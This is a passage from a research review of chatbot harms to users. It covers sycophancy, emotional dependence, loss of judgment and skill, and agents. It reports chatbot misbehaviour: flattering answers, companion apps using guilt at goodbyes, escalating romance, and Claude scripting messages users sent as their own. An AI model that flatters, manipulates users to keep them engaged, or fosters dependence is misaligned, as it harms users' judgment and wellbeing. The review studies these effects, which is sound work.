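Researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that was stronger when a model gave sycophantic answers. They trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In some runs, they artificially added the pattern during training and removed it afterwards, which was meant to reduce how much the model learned the pattern itself. The largest model ended up 53.5 percentage points less sycophantic than the same model trained on the same answers without the added pattern.

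Reducing sycophancy didn't reliably make the models better at refusing harmful requests. On 296 plainly harmful requests, the largest model's refusal rate rose by only 1.7 points. The smallest model became 43 points less sycophantic, but its refusal rate fell by 7.1 points. Avoiding flattery and recognizing a dangerous request seem to be largely separate abilities.

The results were different when the researchers added a sentence to each request that pressured the model to comply, for example through praise or disappointment. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers had made the models much worse at refusing under this pressure, and the altered training prevented much of the damage.

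| Model size | Refusals under pressure lost through sycophancy training | Regained with the altered training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 7.8 points | 17.6 points |
| 9 billion parameters | 25.3 points | 14.5 points |
| 35 billion parameters | 27.7 points | 26.4 points |

Wang and colleagues had trained these models to flatter, and they selected the training runs in the table, some after seeing earlier results. The figures therefore don't predict what would happen if a company made its normal chatbot less sycophantic. The pressure also came in a single message, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit would last through the 101-message conversations in which Salmani and Lewis saw safeguards weaken.

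Developers can't use a lower sycophancy score as a substitute for testing dangerous requests. Safety tests can also miss sycophancy, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when its flattering update passed tests designed mainly with malicious users in mind.

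## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that damages the user's life or is hard to give up. It can be harmful even when every reply is kind, accurate and free of flattery, because the harm lies in how the reliance affects the rest of the user's life.

### What counts as dependence

People can use a chatbot heavily, enjoy it or get emotional support from it without becoming emotionally dependent on it. A woman who practises French with a chatbot for two hours a day uses it heavily, but not for comfort. A man who looks forward to discussing films with one enjoys it without being harmed. Someone who rehearses an apology with a chatbot and then rings his sister has relied on it for comfort, and may end up closer to her.

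The phrase "hard to give up" should be read narrowly, since most people would also find it hard to give up a good friend. Difficulty giving up a chatbot is a better sign of dependence if the user has tried to cut down and failed.

A harder case is a recently divorced man who talks to a chatbot every evening. He feels better each time, but he sees his friends less each month. The table gives made-up figures, with loneliness rated from 0 to 10.

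| Month | Meetings with friends | Loneliness before a chat | Loneliness after a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| February | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| March | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| April | 3 | 8 | 6 |

A researcher who asked him how lonely he felt before and after each chat would find a two-point improvement every time. But he is lonelier after a chat in April than he was before a chat in January.

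When a chatbot user starts seeing his friends less, whether he is dependent depends on the reason. If he declines invitations because the chatbot is easier company, he meets the definition of dependence. If two of his friends have moved away, the chatbot may be softening a loss that would have happened anyway. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know how often he would have seen his friends without the chatbot.

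The chats could cause the decline even if he has plenty of free time. Ifländer and colleagues suggest that someone used to a chatbot may lose patience with the misunderstandings of ordinary friendship. His friends also lose his company, a loss that no measure of his own wellbeing would include.

### Trials that last for weeks

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the first large trials (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use and emotional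 dependence, defined as distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it.

People who chatted for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot at the end of the month, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. Participants chose how long to chat, so this doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes.

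At equal amounts of use, people randomly assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those assigned to text. However, the voices also led people to chat for longer, so adjusting for time leaves out part of their effect. The type of conversation, also randomly assigned, had mixed effects. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those given open-ended conversations.

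Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what chatbots do compared with no chatbot. Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Use was also mostly light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects its users. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as claiming to have feelings or showing a friend's interest in the user. They made five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm, by adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts. They then randomly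 assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points, so a developer that trains on users' first impressions would overestimate how much they will like a warm chatbot a month later. But people's attachment didn't fade. Those with warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future was about 6 points stronger.

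The effects were strongest at a moderate level of warmth, perhaps because the warmest version was too warm. The median model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than that moderate level.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the chatbot less over time but were increasingly sad to leave it. This pattern, which they call a sign of dependency, appeared in 23% of participants. That figure means little by itself, since a quarter of people would show the pattern if both trends went up or down at random. The comparison between groups is better evidence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects, there was one more for every 11 people.

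This is evidence of attachment, which is only part of dependence. Over the four weeks, warm versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. The divorced man's decline took four months, whereas these participants spent ten minutes a day with a chatbot that a researcher had chosen.

Attachment to chatbots may also be less compelling than some fear. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. It reports that, four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

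### Taking the chatbot away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. Its members also reported seeing more people in person, and they worked about as long as before. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely than the other group. Their general mood didn't measurably change.

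Few of these participants seem to have been emotionally dependent. About 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the ban they asked family or colleagues for things they would normally ask the AI for, such as recipes. Chatbots may therefore make people slightly lonelier by replacing the small favours they ask of each other, even if they aren't attached to the chatbot, and a test for emotional dependence would not detect this.

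The result warrants some caution. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About 86% of the two-week group finished the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn a much larger bonus. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference in several ways and got similar estimates. They also recruited only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who would have found giving it up hardest.

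### How common dependence is

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It reports that about 0.15% of users in a given week, or 150,000 out of every 100 million, show possible signs of heightened attachment.

Small detection errors can distort the estimate because the signs are so rare. Suppose one user in 1,000 is dependent, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would flag 800 dependent people and 999 others. The resulting estimate of 0.18% would look plausible, but more than half of the people flagged would not be dependent. The detector would also miss the divorced man if he never mentioned his friends.

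Using a chatbot for company is much more common than this. Among the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33% had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, and 8% did so weekly. Most of these users used general-purpose chatbots, so rules that cover only companion apps would miss much of this use.

Psychologists see the more serious cases. In April 2026 the American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in the United States. Its *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 36% said patients were developing some dependency on a chatbot. Of the psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had also noticed patients feeling supported or validated, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping.

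The survey is good evidence that clinicians encounter dependence, but a poor guide to how common it is among patients. The 36% is a share of psychologists, so a psychologist with one dependent patient out of 50 counts the same as one with 20. It is also unclear from the announcement whether the figure covers all the psychologists or only those whose patients had ongoing conversations. Only 6.3% completed the survey, and those who had seen problems may have been more willing to respond.

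### Loneliness as a cause of chatbot use

Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so heavy use would be linked to loneliness even if chatbots were harmless. *Disrupted Companionship* cites research in which people with smaller social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and such use was associated with lower wellbeing. This could mean that chatbots make people lonelier, or that isolated people were already worse off.

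Both may be true of one person. The divorced man might start chatting because he is lonely, then see less of his friends because he is chatting. To separate cause from effect, researchers have to change how much or in what way people use chatbots. The two-week ban did this for ordinary assistants, and its results suggest that AI use causes at least some of the loneliness.

Chatbots probably also relieve loneliness in the short term. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarizes research in which companions eased loneliness by being available and making users feel heard, which especially helped isolated people. But heavy, dependent use could displace human contact and make loneliness worse. Both can be true, as they are for the divorced man. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm versions improved people's mood more than cold ones right after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the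 month and didn't lead to better mental health.

An hour of relief with a chatbot each evening may be good for someone who is housebound and has no friendships for it to displace. The trials mostly studied the general population, so they don't show how chatbots affect people in this situation, who may benefit most from a companion and would miss it most.

### Testing how chatbots respond

OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which the user shows signs of dependence or distress. For example, a user writes that he would rather talk to AI than to people. In OpenAI's example of a good answer, the chatbot thanks him, says it wants to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes people harder to talk to.

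OpenAI's figures from October 2025 compare an updated GPT-5 with older models on difficult conversations. An automated grader judged whether the replies followed the company's guidelines, and clinicians separately compared the new model with GPT-4o.

| Subject | Previous GPT-5: replies following the guidelines | Updated GPT-5 | Fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
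| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |

The automated grader's results for emotional reliance imply that bad replies fell from 50% to 3%, a 94% reduction. Clinicians found a much smaller reduction. They compared the update with a different model, which may explain some of the gap, but an automated grader can also reward a model for using phrases that match the guidelines. Clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts don't have a settled standard for a good reply.

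OpenAI said it would include emotional reliance in its standard tests before future releases. In the latest results, from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18, although its largest gains were on other subjects. OpenAI chose unusually difficult examples, so the scores don't measure how often failures occur in normal use.

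*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt. These tactics kept people engaged for longer. Ifländer and colleagues note that in the logs of harmed users that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots were more likely to escalate romantic framing once a user had introduced it.

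All of these tests measure the quality of the chatbot's replies. A model could give the divorced man an excellent reply about the value of friendship every evening, and he could enjoy reading it but still stay home. Researchers would have to follow the users, as they do in the trials, to find out whether better replies reduce dependence.

### Reducing dependence

ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks during long sessions, but OpenAI gives no separate figures on whether the reminders change what people do. Reminders based on session length would also miss many of the relevant users, such as the divorced man, who might talk for only 20 minutes a night. In the two-week ban, loneliness fell most among people who had been using ChatGPT for the most months or years, while the time they spent on it each day made no detectable difference.

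Referring users to other people addresses the harm more directly. OpenAI trains its models to encourage users to contact friends, family or professionals. The company estimates that its 2025 update cut bad replies about emotional reliance by about 80% in real use, but it doesn't report how many users then contacted anyone.

The best evidence supports making chatbots less relationship-seeking. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became less attached to the cold versions, found them just as helpful, and liked them more as the weeks passed. Making chatbots as cold as possible would be a mistake, though. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

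Some companies apply stricter limits to children. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users known or predicted to be under 18, and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Predicting age from behaviour avoids asking everyone for identity documents, but will sometimes mistake adults for children and children for adults. Character.AI, a companion service, went further and barred under-18s from open-ended chat in late 2025.

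California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is an AI if they could reasonably think it was human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Reminders three hours apart would hardly ever have reached the participants in Fang and colleagues' trial, whose heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day.

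Many participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became attached to a chatbot even though they knew it was a machine, which adds to doubts about notices that remind users of this. China's measures against overdependence, in force since July 2026, address the harm more directly, but they are harder to enforce because a provider has to identify dependence before it can prevent it.

### When a companion changes or disappears

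Changing or withdrawing a companion chatbot can hurt its users, even when the aim is to protect them. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) collects 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a company altered or withdrew a chatbot that people used for companionship. They include OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, which some users experienced as losing a friend, and Replika's removal of erotic role-play without warning. Half of the changes, including Character.AI's ban on under-18s, were made for safety or legal reasons.

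For 19 of these cases, the researchers measured how the language in related Reddit communities changed over the following two weeks. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%. If 5% of posts had expressed anxiety before a change, about 5.5% would afterwards. The uncertainty range for suicidal expression includes a slight fall.

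Changes that took away something central to the relationship, such as a particular model, raised the odds of suicidal expression by 46% compared with milder changes. Loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations or keep using the previous version for a while.

These figures describe posts, so they can't show that any individual became suicidal. Upset users may have posted more while contented ones stayed quiet, and software trained to recognize despair may misclassify a post saying that a companion has "died". Do and colleagues also mostly selected changes that had already provoked complaints, so the average looks worse than it would for typical updates.

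Their results seem to conflict with those of the two-week ban, after which people felt less lonely. But the participants in that trial had agreed to stop, knew they could start again afterwards and mostly used AI for work. None of this applies to a Replika user who loses a partner overnight, so the trial doesn't support abruptly cutting off dependent users.

Advance notice may help. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an interaction with an AI reduced their sense of loss, particularly if they were strongly attached. But when the companion service Soulmate gave about a week's warning before it closed, many of the 58 users in one study still described the closure as a death. A week is also little time for someone like the divorced man to rebuild the friendships he has neglected.

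## Loss of judgment and skill

People who let a chatbot make their decisions or do their work may start acting on judgments that aren't their own, or become unable to do the work themselves. They may not notice this loss, whereas a user whose companion chatbot disappears notices at once.

### Situational disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, call the loss of judgment situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

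- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate
- their value judgments don't reflect their own values
- their actions don't fit their values

By values, Sharma and colleagues mean lasting principles that guide someone across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. A chatbot might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, which would make her beliefs inaccurate. Or she might know the facts, but the chatbot might pressure her, without her realizing it, to put economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or she might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but ask a chatbot to write her public comment because she has so little time. If the comment doesn't express her position, her action doesn't fit her values. The same would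 be true if she favoured the development and the chatbot steered her towards saving the trees.

In the case of the public comment, she hasn't lost any ability, since she could write her own comment tomorrow. Situational disempowerment therefore differs from deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a system does the task instead. Sharma and colleagues also point out that people can lose a skill without being disempowered. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation can still go where she wants.

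A change in behaviour isn't necessarily disempowering either. If a chatbot correctly tells the woman about the endangered species and she changes her mind, she is better able to act on her values. Deference isn't necessarily disempowering, since children reasonably defer to their parents and patients to their doctors. If she lets the chatbot write her comment and it writes what she would have written, she has deferred to it without being disempowered.

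The part about value judgments is the hardest to apply. Suppose she argues with the chatbot for an hour and decides that jobs matter more to her than trees. She may have given in to pressure, or she may have worked out what she really thinks. Later regret would suggest pressure, but a lack of regret wouldn't rule it out, since the chatbot may have won her over completely.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

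A transcript rarely shows what a user values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls the prescriptions. That potential exists even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

The researchers sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intent. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment. It also rated four factors that might make disempowerment more likely: how much the user treated the AI as an authority, was attached to it, relied on it, and was vulnerable, for example during a mental health crisis.

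| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 0.33%, or 1 in 300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted value judgments and for distorted actions was rarer than severe potential for false beliefs, but each still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

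In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis, and told them to "wait 3-4 hours" before replying. The users seemed to send the messages with few or no changes. Some people who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In these cases, users usually asked Claude to confirm a belief, judge a partner's character or tell them what to do, and they rarely objected to the answer. Sycophancy was the most common mechanism behind false beliefs. Most users who adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, so looking for regret is a poor way to detect this kind of disempowerment.

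### What a rate of 1 in 1,000 means

If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100,000 a day, or 36.5 million a year. Sharma and colleagues estimate that at this volume, 76,000 conversations a day would have severe potential for false beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The volume is hypothetical and the rates come from Claude, so these numbers only illustrate the scale.

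These rates are also per conversation, not per person. If each user has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, a rate of 0.076% gives an average of 0.4 severe conversations per user per year. If these were spread at random, about a third of users would have at least one in a year (1 − 0.99924⁵²⁰), but if each affected user had 40, only 1% of users would be affected.

An occasional bad conversation for a third of users would be a reason to change the chatbot's answers in general, while 40 a year for a few users would be a reason to find and help those people. The study can't show which pattern is closer to the truth, because it didn't follow users from one conversation to the next.

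### Higher approval and a rise during 2025

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated thumbs-up more often than average. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment and across different subjects.

Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values. This makes sense, because someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't.

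Training on such ratings could make a chatbot more disempowering. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a standard preference model to score the answers. Disempowering answers were about as common among the highest-scoring answers as among all of them, so the preference model did little to either encourage or prevent disempowerment.

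Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common during 2025, rising sharply around June, though the overall rate stayed below 10%. People also had more conversations about high-risk subjects over this period, but that explains at most part of the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or the models may have made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people left ratings to complain about them and personal conversations became a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which of these explanations is right.

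The rates are also uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The initial filter removed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Other chatbots may have different rates, because they behave differently and attract different users.

A single transcript also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. A man who sends a scripted message to his girlfriend might otherwise have sent a worse one, or asked a friend who would have called her "toxic" just as quickly. The study has no comparison group of people who took their problems to friends.

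### Learning with an AI's help

Researchers can get more direct evidence of deskilling by taking the AI away and testing what people can do without it. The concern for students and other learners is that they never acquire a skill at all.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. One group practised maths with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which guided them through the reasoning instead of simply giving them answers. Both tools ran on GPT-4. A third group practised without AI.

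Students with GPT Base did 48% better in practice than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. All the students then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without it, while GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm. For example, if students without AI scored 30 out of 100 both times, the GPT Base group would score about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam.

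A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think GPT Base was helping. Even GPT Tutor's much larger gain in practice didn't lead to a similar gain on the exam. These results come from one school subject and an old model, so they can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Later studies disagree about the average effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes several of them:

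- Fan and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT to some of 117 participants. It improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned.
- A set of 2026 trials with 1,222 participants found that AI improved people's immediate performance but lowered their later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.
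- Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised 211 participants' scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

These studies suggest that what people ask an AI to do matters more than whether they use one. However, participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning students to different tutors, so their study is the best evidence here that a tool's design affects learning.

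### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Employees also have to learn on the job, often while trying to finish something quickly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. They had 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

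The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had encountered more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one in the AI group) and probably learned from fixing them.

The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant.

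| How programmers used the assistant | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
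| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are far too small to support firm conclusions, and the score of 86% comes from only two people. The programmers also chose how to use the assistant. But the results are consistent with the studies of students, since people who asked for explanations did better than those who had the assistant solve the problem.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke questions some readers' claim that the study proves AI makes people slower and less able. The study doesn't show that AI makes people slower, since it found no significant difference in the time taken with and without AI, and people who pasted in the assistant's code finished fastest. Those who retyped the code by hand took about as long as the group without AI, and learned no more than those who pasted it.

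The study also can't show how skills develop over a career, because the session took about an hour and the participants didn't need Trio for their jobs. More than half of them had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, describes the participants as "mostly junior". The study therefore provides little evidence about beginners. Shen and Tamkin didn't test AI agents, but they expect them to reduce learning further because agents require even less from the programmer.

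### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that people can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and remove them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer.

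Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the doctor's screen but was switched on only on certain days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

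The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true change could be small or large. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

It isn't clear that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 after, including those done with its help. Doctors may have been busier, and the patients were different. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. This could partly be chance, since unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

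The results of examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the rate before the centres had AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Earlier randomized trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Either using AI had made these doctors worse even when they had its help, or something else had lowered detection after the centres introduced it.

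Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the passage of time is unlikely to explain the results, because experienced doctors' skills wouldn't change much in a few months. But the same reasoning makes it less likely that the doctors lost a skill so quickly. They may have paid less attention once they were used to the AI pointing things out, which is closer to the explanation the researchers prefer. If so, the problem might be easier to reverse, but the study didn't test this.

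In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a separate colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". The evidence that AI deskills experienced doctors is therefore worth taking seriously but far from settled.

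### When losing a skill is a harm

Losing a skill is a harm only if it sets back someone's interests. A driver who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer read a paper map has lost very little if her phone nearly always works, and she can usually tell when it has sent her to the wrong place. The same loss could be dangerous if she goes walking in remote mountains, where a flat battery might leave her with no way to find her route.

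Mistakes in medical judgment are much harder to notice than mistakes in navigation. A doctor who misses an adenoma may not find out for years, if ever, and the patient suffers the consequences. The doctor also needs diagnostic skill to notice when the AI is wrong, whereas a driver can tell she has arrived at the wrong house without knowing how to read a map.

Still, patients could be better off overall even if doctors become worse without AI. Suppose AI raises the detection rate from 28.4% to 36.5%, in line with the earlier trials, while the rate without it falls to 22.4%. If doctors use AI in a share *a* of examinations, the overall rate is

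*D* = 36.5*a* + 22.4(1 − *a*)

This is higher than the original 28.4% if *a* is more than about 0.43. A hospital that used AI in nine out of ten examinations would find adenomas in about 35% of all its examinations. But if the rate with AI is only 25.3%, as it was in Poland, no amount of AI use would bring the hospital back to 28.4%.

The answer depends on how much AI helps, which the earlier trials may exaggerate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in those trials may also have become worse at working without AI, which would have made AI look better by comparison. Average detection rates also don't show what happens when the AI breaks down, or whether new doctors learn to work without it. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of skill among its doctors, but it would need to keep enough people who can tell when the system has failed and do the job without it.

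### Testing support for people's judgment

Other researchers test the chatbots themselves. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models with 3,000 simulated user messages. They define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. The benchmark measures whether a model does six things:

- asks clarifying questions when important information is missing
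- avoids manipulating the user's values
- corrects misinformation
- leaves important life decisions to the user
- encourages learning
- maintains social boundaries, for example by declining to be the user's partner

Another model scores each reply, starting at 10 points and deducting points for specific faults. In the learning tests, a reply loses 7 points for giving the final answer and 4 for not asking guiding questions. A reply that gives a student the answer but otherwise teaches well would score 3.

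The models showed low to moderate support for agency overall, and results varied widely between developers and behaviours. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. In the value manipulation tests, the user cares about something unusual, such as palindromes, and must choose between it and an ordinary benefit, such as money. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the ordinary benefit.

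This is a clever way to test whether a model respects values it has no reason to share. But a good friend might also question whether palindromes are worth losing money over. Similarly, the benchmark rewards clarifying questions, which an experienced user may find annoying. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge these trade-offs and advise developers not to aim for the highest possible score.

The learning tests also leave out the most worrying case, a student who asks for the answer because he wants to finish his homework and go to bed. The simulated students ask for guidance and say they don't want the answer, so the model only has to do as they ask. The benchmark doesn't show whether the model would encourage a student to learn when he only wants the answer, or whether he would accept the encouragement.

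All the scores come from single replies to simulated users, and Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomized trials to find out how these behaviours affect real people.

### Keeping judgment and skill

The evidence is strongest for tutoring modes, because GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm that GPT Base caused in the same experiment. Shen and Tamkin mention similar commercial features, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, but report no trial of them. A mode that users can turn off may help less than GPT Tutor, because the students in Turkey couldn't switch to GPT Base when they got stuck.

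Another remedy is to ask for the user's view first. Before writing the comment about the forest, a chatbot could ask the woman what she thinks of the development and what matters most to her. This would take her a minute and make the comment more likely to express her position. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing when they make people think before accepting an AI's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. But people who rely less on AI during a task don't necessarily keep the skill afterwards. Sharma and colleagues also propose measures for future research, such as having the AI periodically check in with the user.

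People can also practise without the tool, but the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. After they began using AI, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it (648 of 1,382). If AI did cause the fall in detection, regular work without it did not prevent that fall.

One possible reason is that doctors get little feedback in ordinary work. A doctor who misses a growth on a day without AI usually has no way of knowing. Practising on real patients also means withholding a tool that might help them. Hospitals could avoid both problems by having doctors practise on recorded examinations with known results, although they would need a trial to find out whether this keeps detection rates up.

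## Harm from long sequences of agent actions

The doctors in the Polish study still carried out every examination themselves, with or without AI, whereas an agent does the work itself, and its steps may take effect without anyone checking them first.

### What makes a system an agent

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more it shows four features:

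- **Underspecification:** it can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if its designers built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions about the distant future.

For example, someone who writes a literature review with a search engine chooses the search terms, reads the papers and decides which ones matter. With a more agentic system, they only have to give the topic. This saves them a lot of work, but they no longer choose the papers and may not be able to.

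Chan and colleagues argue that people remain responsible however agentic a system is, just as an employer is liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. Many companies have published little about how they meet this responsibility. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which uses the same four features, found that only 19.4% of the systems it listed disclosed a formal safety policy.

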